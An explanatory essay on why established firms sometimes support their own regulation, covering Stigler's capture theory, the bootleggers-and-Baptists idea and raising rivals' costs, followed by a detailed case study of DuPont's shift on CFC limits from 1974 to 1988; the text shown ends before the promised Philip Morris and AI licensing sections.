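# Incumbent firms backing regulation that favors them: DuPont and CFCs, Philip Morris and the FDA, and AI licensing

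## How a firm can gain from being regulated: the theory from 1971 to 1983

Large firms sometimes ask a government to regulate them, although companies usually resist new rules, which cost money to follow and give officials a say in decisions that managers would rather make alone. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, a family of refrigerant chemicals. Philip Morris campaigned for federal oversight of cigarettes. From 2023, several leading AI developers called for licensing of the most capable models, including their own.

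Economists can explain a firm's support for regulation by self-interest. A rule can make a firm richer by costing it less than it costs competitors, or by raising prices more than it raises costs. The idea applies above all to incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market. Most of the theory dates from 1971 to 1983, and much of it came from economists at the University of Chicago and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that polices competition.

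### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued that regulation normally "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He was disputing the common view of regulation as a public remedy that sometimes went wrong. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought his theory could explain those too. Economists now use the term regulatory capture for the general phenomenon of officials writing or applying rules to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

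Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state's powers to tax, spend, forbid and compel. The first two are cash and control over the entry of new competitors. An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product, as butter producers wished to suppress margarine. Finally, it may want official price-fixing, since a private agreement on prices is hard to maintain among more than a few firms.

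Stigler used American oil policy to explain why industries often ask the government for something other than cash. Quotas on imported oil cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have taken a share of it. Control over entry avoids this problem, and Stigler thought that every industry with enough political power would seek it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

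Stigler argues that voters tolerate such regulation mostly because learning about it takes more effort than it is worth to them. Each driver loses a little from an oil quota and would have to study the subject to know it, whereas the oil companies gain or lose a great deal and know exactly how much. A legislator who turns down ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, while the people he protected hardly notice.

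Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s the states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railroad station, but 7,000 for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Stigler also tried to predict when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, using each one's size and concentration in cities. He conceded that these results were not robust, because more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

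Stigler found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which counts against the idea that the largest firms write the rules for themselves. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. His theory explains how an industry gains from regulation, but the claim that large firms gain at the expense of small ones needs a separate argument.

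Later economists have mostly kept asking Stigler's question but have given more qualified answers. An essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in his article, starting with overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, also prefers a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

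### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler said little about why rules that enrich an industry are so often promoted in the name of health, safety or clean air. Bruce Yandle encountered that puzzle at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body he joined in 1976, where he reviewed regulations that other agencies proposed. He arrived thinking that regulators chose expensive methods because they knew no economics. For example, they had ordered petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money.

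In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), published while he was executive director of the FTC, Bruce Yandle recalled that many regulators knew quite a bit of economics. The industry representatives surprised him more, because they did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of some of the rules.

Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws in parts of the United States that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the closures on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. In the theory, a Baptist is any party that supports a rule on moral or public-interest grounds, and a bootlegger is any party that supports the same rule because it profits, whether or not the two conspire or even speak to each other.

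In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described the Baptists as making the visible moral case for a rule, while the bootleggers spend part of their expected profits on getting it through the political process. Baptists also monitor enforcement afterwards, so the bootleggers don't have to. Bootleggers care about the exact wording of a rule, while Baptists care more about its principle. A ban on *drinking* on Sundays, for example, might please the Baptists just as well as a ban on selling, but it would take away the bootleggers' customers.

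Politicians find such a coalition easy to serve because one vote in the legislature earns them both electoral support and campaign money, and they have a respectable reason to give in public. Regulators have reason to be content too. Yandle came to think that they try to minimize their own costs, which come from making mistakes, enforcing rules, and annoying legislators with factories in their districts. A simple rule that treats everyone alike keeps these costs low, whatever it does to the cost of clean air. Such rules are also hard to remove. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), about another regulatory economist's experience over several administrations, reports that companies favor less regulation in general but often have reason to resist the repeal of particular rules.

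### Four ways to profit from a rule

The Sunday example shows the simplest kind of gain, in which the law forces a competitor to close. In most industries, the rule also binds the firm that supports it, so the firm has to profit less directly.

**A limit on output.** When a rule caps how much an industry may sell, the price rises, and the firms still allowed to sell earn more on each unit. Economists call this extra profit a quota rent. Suppose buyers will pay a price *p* = 17 − 0.1*q* when the industry sells *q* units, and each unit costs 6 to make. At an output of 100, the price is 7, the margin is 1 and the industry earns 100. If the government cuts output to 50, the price rises to 12, the margin to 6 and the industry's profit to 300. A firm that used to sell 40 of the 100 units and may now sell 20 of the 50 increases its profit from 40 to 120 without inventing or improving anything.

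The firms could in principle have agreed to cut output, but such an agreement is a cartel. Cartels are generally illegal, and each member has a reason to cheat by producing more, since a unit that costs 6 sells for 12. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, point out that a rule can take the place of the agreement. Coggins, Goodkind and colleagues (2018), in *Price Effects, Inefficient Environmental Policy, and Windfall Profits*, examine the same mechanism in pollution control, where a cap on emissions can reduce output and raise the price.

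A cap that is too tight no longer benefits the industry, which matters for any rule meant to end in a ban. With these numbers, a cap of 10 units gives a price of 16 and a profit of 100, no better than before the rule. A tighter cap makes the industry worse off, and a full ban eliminates its profit. Whether firms keep the rent also depends on how the government allocates the permits. If it auctioned the right to sell those 50 units, firms would bid up to 6 for each, and the 300 would go to the treasury.

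Yandle's example of an output limit is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply with the rules. The restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, lumber prices rose sharply, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81 percent to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser plainly gained from the rule, but that does not prove it had worked to bring the rule about.

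**A rule that restricts one product may create demand for another that the firm sells.** The firm gains if it makes more on the replacement than it loses on the original. This is most likely when the replacement has a higher profit margin and rivals cannot make it, perhaps because the firm holds the patent. Without the rule, buyers would not have switched while the old product stayed cheap. In a variant from the coal industry, the 1977 Clean Air Act required scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust, at all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal. That removed much of the reason to buy low-sulfur coal from the West. Interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the East celebrated the law alongside most environmental groups, and Yandle named it the bootlegger-and-Baptist rule of the decade.

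Compliance costs can weigh more on small firms because much of the expense of following a rule does not depend on how much a firm sells. Large and small firms need the same lawyers, laboratory tests and paperwork. If those cost $10 million a year, a firm that sells 100 million units pays 10 cents a unit and a firm that sells 5 million pays $2. If sales do not change, the large firm is better off when the price rises by more than 10 cents. With a 50-cent rise, it makes an extra $40 million a year after paying for compliance, and the small firm loses $7.5 million.

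That is a case of raising rivals' costs, which means gaining because competitors' costs rise more than one's own. Salop and Scheffman (1983) formalized the idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They focused on private conduct, such as inducing suppliers to boycott a competitor, and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Raising rivals' costs works better because the firm profits at once and doesn't need to drive its rivals out of the market, since higher costs already weaken them. They also observed that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

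Their condition for a profit compares two numbers. Hold the dominant firm's output fixed. The strategy pays if the price the firm can charge for that output goes up by more than its average cost. In their model the price rise depends on what happens to the rivals:

price rise = (rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (1 + *e* / (*s* × *r*))

Here marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, *e* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, *s* is the rivals' share of the market, and *r* is the percentage by which rivals expand their sales when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose rivals have half the market, *e* is 0.5 and *r* is 2. If the rivals' marginal cost rises by $1, the price rises by about 67 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If buyers respond more strongly to price, with *e* at 2, the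 limit falls to about 33 cents, so the strategy is better suited to products that people find hard to give up.

The $10 million in the example is a fixed cost. It does not change what it costs to make one more unit, so on its own it gives existing rivals no reason to raise their prices. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs instead. Unless a fixed compliance bill drives some small firms out or discourages new ones from entering, the price will not rise and the large firm will have spent $10 million for no gain.

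Salop and Scheffman credited the political version of the argument, in which firms seek rules that raise costs for their rivals and possibly for themselves, to Maloney and McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982). Researchers have since disagreed about several industries, including cotton textiles, where the federal government limited the dust that workers could breathe. Maloney and McCormick found that the rule gave larger cotton firms an advantage. A later study, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, followed share prices through the main events in the making of the rule and found no such advantage. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected.

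Other evidence is more favorable to the theory. In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, Pashigian cited many studies of private interests using public powers to enrich themselves in other fields, and doubted that environmental regulation was an exception. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman's examples are the testing of new drugs, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, whose administrative costs led many small banks to exit, but neither example shows who asked for the rules.

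**Barriers to new products.** Market shares usually shift when a firm introduces a better or cheaper product, so a rule that makes new products hard to launch tends to preserve existing shares. The firm with the largest share has the most to protect. The clearest example is premarket review, which requires an agency to approve a product before anyone may sell it. In Yandle's examples, drug companies with approved medicines gain when consumer groups defend a cautious approval process, and holders of permits for approved insecticides gain when environmental groups oppose easier entry for new ones, even when the new ones are less risky. Standards that set stricter limits for new factories than for old ones have a similar effect.

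Firms can also keep newcomers out with less political spending than it takes to hurt established rivals, so Salop and colleagues call excluding entrants a "better buy." They treat a rule as something competing firms bid for through lobbying, lawsuits and campaign contributions. An established rival will spend heavily to stop a rule that threatens its factories. A company that has yet to enter has invested nothing and will spend less, though its future output would have lowered the price just as much.

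Their bidding model also implies that a firm seeking advantage may back a compromise its competitors can tolerate, which looks like moderation from outside. Suppose a harsh rule is worth 100 to the firm and costs its rivals 80, while a milder rule is worth 90 and costs them 50. If the firm can win merely by threatening to outspend its rivals, it prefers the harsh rule. If it must actually spend as much as they stand to lose, it prefers the milder rule, which nets it 40 rather than 20.

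### Other reasons to support a rule

A firm may also back regulation of itself without any thought of its competitors.

A firm may support a regulation because it expects something worse otherwise. In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Dwight Lee recalls that when President Obama attacked the American drug industry during the campaign for his health care law, the companies responded calmly, gave more money to Democrats, and helped pass a law with provisions that protected their profits. Lee counts them as effective bootleggers. They were also an unpopular industry under threat, so whether they gained depends greatly on whether we compare the law they got with no law at all or with the law they feared. A company can rationally support a bill that leaves it worse off than no law would, if it expects a more harmful law otherwise, even when the bill doesn't hurt its rivals.

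Firms also back regulation for predictability, which often comes with protection from lawsuits. Before federal environmental statutes, people harmed by pollution sued under the common law, which judges build up case by case. Yandle remarks that the judges were somewhat unpredictable and actually shut polluters down. Under a statute, a company knows what it must do and can cite its compliance as a defense before a jury. National firms have a related reason to want one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, especially if it includes preemption, where a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Firms seeking predictability would lobby the same way as firms seeking a cartel. Yandle himself read the preference for statutes as bootlegging, because an industry can build a nationwide cartel around a federal standard but not around the common law.

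Concern for reputation and the pursuit of profit can lead a firm to the same decision. In June 1998 Shell announced that it was leaving the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth, an environmental organization, took credit and said that Shell had bowed to public pressure. Shell was also promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, and limits on carbon favor gas over coal. Determining which consideration mattered more would require Shell's internal papers, and the people who made the decision may not have known themselves.

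Executives sometimes believe what they say about the dangers of their product, and this can also lead a firm to back regulation. Economic models of regulation mostly leave this motive out, and it is hard to test because a sincere company and a calculating one can make the same public statements. The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a firm that kept supporting a rule after learning that the rule would cost it more than it would cost its rivals.

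### Does the theory explain too much?

Regulation can raise a firm's profits in so many ways that an ingenious observer can find a bootlegger behind almost any rule. Since nearly every rule helps somebody, finding a beneficiary proves very little. The observer can interpret a firm's support for a rule as an attempt to hurt its rivals, its opposition as an attempt to protect its profits, and its silence as a decision to leave the campaigning to the Baptists. Some of the theory's supporters encourage such interpretations. Cato Institute (1996) quotes the economist Robert McCormick as saying that behind the flag of public interest "there is always a private interest lurking in the background." Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists that "They are everywhere."

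The objection is fair against the loose version of the theory. Lee, who admires the theory, offers laws against "price gouging" after natural disasters as a counterexample. Local merchants might like to be rid of outside competition, but the laws hold down their own prices too, and voters' anger is enough to explain why politicians pass them. Salop and colleagues conceded in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence of firms obtaining health or environmental rules for private gain, at least as the whole explanation. They did propose a test that the theory could fail. If a rule offers no plausible way to raise rivals' costs and earn extra profit, private gain through that route can be ruled out as the reason for it. If the rule does offer a way, private gain is still only a possible reason.

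The theory can also fail to fit a case where the motive looks obvious. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins describe an FTC case in which the agency accused the major oil companies of bidding up the price of crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. The companies often worried about the independents in their documents and hinted at ways to shut them out. But the independents were growing and gaining market share, in good part because the majors were selling them surplus fuel. Scheffman, whose job was to find a theory to support the accusation, concluded that the facts did not fit it.

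Five questions, put to each case separately, make the theory harder to satisfy.

1. Did the firm stand to gain relative to its rivals? This calls for a specific mechanism, with figures where they exist, and for a stated alternative: no rule, or the rule that was otherwise likely.
2. Does the record show that the firm acted for that reason? Internal memoranda and the timing of decisions count for more than speeches. An opportunity to profit is not yet a motive.
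3. Did weaker rivals object? Firms that expect a rule to hurt them ought to fight it. Their silence is awkward for the theory, though not fatal, since small firms may be too scattered to organize and future entrants have no lobbyists.
4. Did the gain arrive? Prices, profits and market shares after the rule can show whether the expected advantage was real. A firm may of course have sought an advantage and misjudged it.
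5. Does the public-interest case stand without the firm? One sets aside everything the company said and paid for, and asks whether the remaining evidence of harm would justify the rule.

The answers can conflict. A company might have a clear opportunity but no documented motive, or a documented motive but no eventual gain. The word "bootlegger" is too imprecise for either case.

### Motive and merit

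Unlike the other four questions, the fifth concerns the rule rather than the firm. The quota example shows that an industry can gain equally from a good rule and a bad one. When output falls from 100 to 50, buyers lose 375, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up, while the industry gains 200. Society is therefore 175 worse off before counting any harm the cut prevents. If each unit does harm worth 1 to third parties, the cut prevents only 50 of harm, which is less than the 175 loss. At 5 per unit, it prevents 250, and society is better off. The industry's profit is 300 in both cases, so it would lobby just as much and quite possibly make the same arguments.

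So whether a firm backs a rule out of greed or sincere belief is not evidence about whether the rule is good. Salop and colleagues point out that a single regulation may both correct a market failure and enrich a group of producers. In the model in *Pollution Regulation of Competitive Markets*, well-chosen limits on pollution can, under a wide range of conditions, leave the regulated firms, their customers and society as a whole better off than no regulation would. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler that regulation is always worse than the problem it is meant to fix, though in some cases it is.

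Knowing a firm's motive is still useful, mainly because it suggests which parts of a rule to examine. A firm that backs a rule for private gain cares about the details, so its interest is more likely to show in the exemptions, deadlines and choice of technology than in the rule's stated purpose. In 1977, the harm from sulfur in the air justified limiting emissions from power plants, but it did little to justify requiring scrubbers at plants that burned low-sulfur coal.

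## DuPont's move from opposing CFC limits to supporting them, 1974 to 1988

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. General Motors' laboratories discovered them in the 1920s, when the available refrigerants were toxic or flammable. By the 1970s manufacturers also used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam, run air conditioners and clean electronic parts. DuPont sold them under the name Freon and was their largest producer. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy written with help from company officials.

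CFCs nevertheless brought in only 2.2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1986, a figure the economist Eugenie Dugoua cites in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021).

### The ozone hypothesis and the aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can turn ozone into ordinary oxygen again and again. Since the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and probably some damage to crops and marine life. This was still a hypothesis, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

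DuPont's officials pledged to stop producing CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment," but they asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while the chemical industry funded $3 million to $5 million of academic research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, a critical account of the company, cites a July 1975 trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale."

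DuPont's chairman at the time, Irving Shapiro, was a lawyer who generally thought it a mistake for chemical companies to fight environmental laws to the end. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with its trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. DuPont was much less willing to accept rules aimed at its own products.

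DuPont's customers began to abandon CFC aerosol propellants before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. By 1978 the federal government had banned most aerosol uses. Switching was cheap because a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant did the same job.

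The ban left American producers with more capacity than they could use. They could not raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont's efforts to cut manufacturing costs did not restore its margins. Most European governments declined to adopt a similar ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling to aerosol makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. This experience with a rule that bound almost only American firms helps explain why DuPont later insisted on an international agreement.

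In 1980, just after the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, the EPA proposed to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and industrial users, to resist the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded, though the Alliance contributed little. The Academy cut its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent in 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

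DuPont also gave up looking for substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on the search in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

### The reversal, 1985 to 1988

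In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned severely each spring. Atmospheric models had not predicted this "hole," only a slow decline over many decades. For the next two years scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

DuPont's scientists had meanwhile noticed that demand for CFCs was growing again. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and forecasts showed demand growing several percent a year indefinitely. In June 1986 Joe Steed, environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, ran models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report, using the growing production as input. Almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. The review concluded that the industry should hold production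 at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

Steed was following US policy as well as the atmospheric science. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and Kevin Fay, who directed the Alliance, believed strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

DuPont waited until the Alliance had announced its change of position before revealing its own. In a statement dated 26 September 1986, DuPont said it still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. But all the models predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions rose to three to five times those levels, and scientists might need decades to determine a safe rate of growth. The company concluded that it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide in the meantime, but it didn't name a figure for the limit.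 It asked for a protocol under the United Nations ozone convention and for any further US regulation to be consistent with that protocol.

European producers distrusted the announcement. They feared DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted the case for a limit, but only one loose enough to let output keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

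Governments went further than any producer wanted. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1990, followed by a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. It also restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join, which made it harder for producers there to undercut producers in member countries.

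DuPont supported this treaty grudgingly. Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the negotiations, told Grist (2011) that American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the 50 percent cut, since they had said only that something like a freeze might be acceptable. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, but the EPA and environmental groups were pushing for a complete phase-out within ten, and DuPont preferred a weaker international agreement to strict domestic rules. Its support also depended on assurances from US officials that the treaty would not give European producers a competitive advantage.

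Six months later DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether. By then, aircraft measurements had linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific group whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 percent in winter. As soon as the report came out, McFarland and Steed recommended curtailing production. Within a week senior management announced a complete phase-out, which the company later said it would finish by the turn of the century. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had argued that if DuPont did not go first, another producer would, and DuPont would lose most of the public credit.

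### The commercial case for a limit

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported regulation because it expected to earn more from the substitutes than it was earning from CFCs. By the mid-1980s CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main products, were commodities with thin margins, and large customers got substantial discounts. The company projected that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, compared with estimates of about 2 to 5 times from the previous round of research.

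Because the substitutes also cost more to make, their higher price does not by itself mean a higher profit. But at the same percentage margin, a higher price lets a firm earn the same profit on fewer sales. Suppose a unit of CFC sells for $1 and leaves a profit of 5 cents. A substitute that sells for $5 with the same 5 percent margin earns 25 cents, so sales could fall by four-fifths before profit fell. If the margin doubled to 10 percent, sales could fall by nine-tenths. DuPont expected to sell less, but it had good reason to expect better margins, because each substitute needed complicated chemical engineering and investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few large companies could manage. DuPont thought it would do well among them because of its research capacity and what Maxwell and Briscoe call its "(limited) progress already made."

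The plan depended on regulation, since customers would not switch while CFCs stayed cheap. Once rules were in place, buyers had little reason to resist for long, because the refrigerant was only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Even a freeze would bring about much of the switch, because manufacturers planning new products would not commit to a chemical that might run short. DuPont and the other producers saw a freeze as the start of a changeover more than as a way to raise the price of CFCs.

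Fear of US-only rules strengthened DuPont's case for supporting an international limit. Such a limit was riskier than no regulation because it relied on substitutes that nobody had yet brought to market. But by mid-1986 Steed thought the likely alternative was strict domestic rules, and an international limit was plainly better for DuPont than a rapid phase-out that bound only American producers.

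The evidence that managers reasoned this way is incomplete. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont officials understood the commercial implications, and they give the company's price projections and its plans for specialty chemicals. But they quote no memorandum from 1986 in which anyone considered the profits from substitutes when deciding whether to support a limit. DuPont did make part of its reasoning public. In the September 1986 statement, it complained that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided "the needed incentives" to commercialize substitutes, and it referred to "significant trade and economic equity questions." Including these passages suggests that the company was not trying to hide its commercial interest.

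Researchers used share prices to test who expected to gain from the cotton dust rules, but the same test is of little use for DuPont. Dugoua points out that CFCs brought in about 2 percent of the company's revenue, too little for investors' reactions to show up in its stock price.

### DuPont's own account

DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division and signed the 1986 statement, wrote in 1988 that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information, according to the abstract of *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. Heckert recalled that DuPont did not hesitate once hard evidence appeared. Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision.

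This account fits 1988 better than 1986. DuPont had pledged to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and in March 1988, within days of receiving such research, it announced that it would stop. In 1986 the evidence was much weaker. The cause of the Antarctic hole was in dispute, and DuPont wrote that the overall uncertainties remained large and would take many years to resolve. It had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait in the early 1980s, but now treated it as a reason to act. Renewed growth in CFC production is a reasonable scientific ground for that change, because delay does more harm when emissions are rising, but several other things had also changed by then.

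Bedsole's testimony may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence of motive. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up the changeover. If so, managers had no need to discuss the commercial question again that week. They also knew that the panel's findings would bring the deadlines forward whatever DuPont did.

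DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the company's decision to support a ban. The circumstances support them, although a popular account attributes the decision to expiring Freon patents. CFCs had been on the market for more than half a century. Allied, ICI, Atochem and others also made them, so DuPont had no monopoly on the basic products to protect. Price competition was the main reason the business earned so little.

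The commercial explanation also has trouble explaining DuPont's behavior in 1980. DuPont already knew then that the substitutes would be expensive, its CFC margins were already poor, and the EPA was proposing to restrict the old products. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough, DuPont should have welcomed the proposal, but it helped organize the opposition. By 1986, a treaty that would also bind the Europeans was under discussion, and the ozone hole had made some kind of regulation look likely whatever the industry said. The scientific findings therefore mattered even to a company that cared only about profit, because without the threat of rules there was no market for the substitutes.

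### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

The European suspicion of 1986 has since become a common belief that DuPont had replacements ready and used the treaty to force them on the world. Some evidence supports this belief. CFC-22, later called HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. HCFCs contain hydrogen in place of some of the chlorine, so they do less damage to ozone, and HFCs contain no chlorine. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the treaty. In 1988 the head of the Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market."

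Any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen plausible substitutes in 1974, Parson told Grist, because the useful ones had to resemble CFCs. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists had been making such compounds since the 1930s. But the industry lacked a cheap way to produce them in bulk, evidence that they were safe to breathe, and refrigerators and air conditioners designed to use them. HCFC-22 was too toxic for many uses and needed different equipment from CFC-12.

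Parson thinks the story of a secret breakthrough first reached print in a 1993 journal article by two researchers who had interviewed ICI executives and believed them. His description matches *Green Consciousness or Dollar Diplomacy?*, which Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study reports the breakthrough only as something European producers feared. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, traced the myth further back, to bad feeling between Americans and Europeans over the supersonic airliner Concorde.

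Dugoua tested the claim by counting the US patents that mentioned each of 14 molecules, by date of application. Scientists and industry experts of the time had identified these molecules as among the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was 28 hazardous air pollutants with broadly similar industrial uses and similar patent trends before 1987, but no connection with ozone. Without such a group, a general rise in chemical patenting could look like an effect of the treaty.

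Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it gained about 21 more a year than the comparison group did, an increase of almost 400 percent. A second method treated the 14 molecules as one group and compared them with a weighted blend of pollutants chosen to match the group's record before the treaty. The result was 84 extra patents a year for the whole group, a smaller increase of about 135 percent. The second estimate is safer because it counts each patent only once, whereas the first counts a patent again for every substitute it mentions, and about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one.

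Both estimates are unchanged in Dugoua's June 2023 manuscript, dated three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the paper. In the published article (2025), Dugoua also concludes that the treaty increased innovation and disputes the idea that substitutes were readily available.

The timing of the patents matters more than their number in judging whether DuPont kept inventions secret. Several companies were working on the same molecules, and a firm that delayed its application risked losing the patent to a competitor. If DuPont had been hiding finished inventions while regulation seemed remote, it would probably have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed. The monthly counts rise gradually, with no such spike, both for the industry and for DuPont and Allied, the two companies with the most patents. Most of those two companies' applications came after 1989.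 The pattern was much the same for firms with and without earlier patents on the substitutes.

By the autumn of 1986 DuPont expected limits, so it might have applied early for patents on its secret work, but the yearly totals of applications are flat until 1987. The test could miss a small spike, though, because DuPont and Allied each applied for only a handful of patents a month. In the weeks after the treaty, both companies also applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, which Dugoua takes as a sign that they probably had a head start in some technologies. The evidence counts strongly against a hidden stock of finished substitutes, but it is consistent with a lead in research, which DuPont had never concealed.

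DuPont's own forecasts also suggest that it still had much work to do on alternatives to CFCs. In September 1986 it estimated that it could introduce them in volume in roughly five years, given the right incentives. In March 1988 its officials still said that replacements for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. HFC-134a had yet to pass its safety tests, and Steed said that a promising solvent had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. Companies that want more time have reasons to exaggerate such difficulties, and DuPont did eventually move faster than it had forecast. By 1989 it planned to start commercial production of HFC-134a before the end of 1990. Falkner adds that ICI, DuPont's main European rival, expected to follow only several months later.

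In 1986, DuPont had a list of possible substitutes that its competitors also knew about, its research from the 1970s, a patented process for making HFC-134a, and one partial substitute already on sale. It also had the money and chemists to develop the other substitutes, and it expected to do so before its competitors. It did not yet have a finished replacement for CFC-11 or CFC-12 in their main uses.

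### A seller of both products

DuPont fits awkwardly into the role of Yandle's bootlegger, who sells liquor when the law shuts the legal bars. It was the largest seller of the product about to be restricted and also hoped to sell the replacement, so its gain depended on the pace of the phase-out. If CFCs were phased out too quickly, DuPont's CFC plants would close before the substitutes were ready, and customers might find ways to do without either product. With too long a phase-out, customers would keep buying cheap CFCs and the new plants would stand idle. The environmental groups, who play the part of Yandle's Baptists, wanted CFCs gone within a decade, while DuPont asked for two or three decades.

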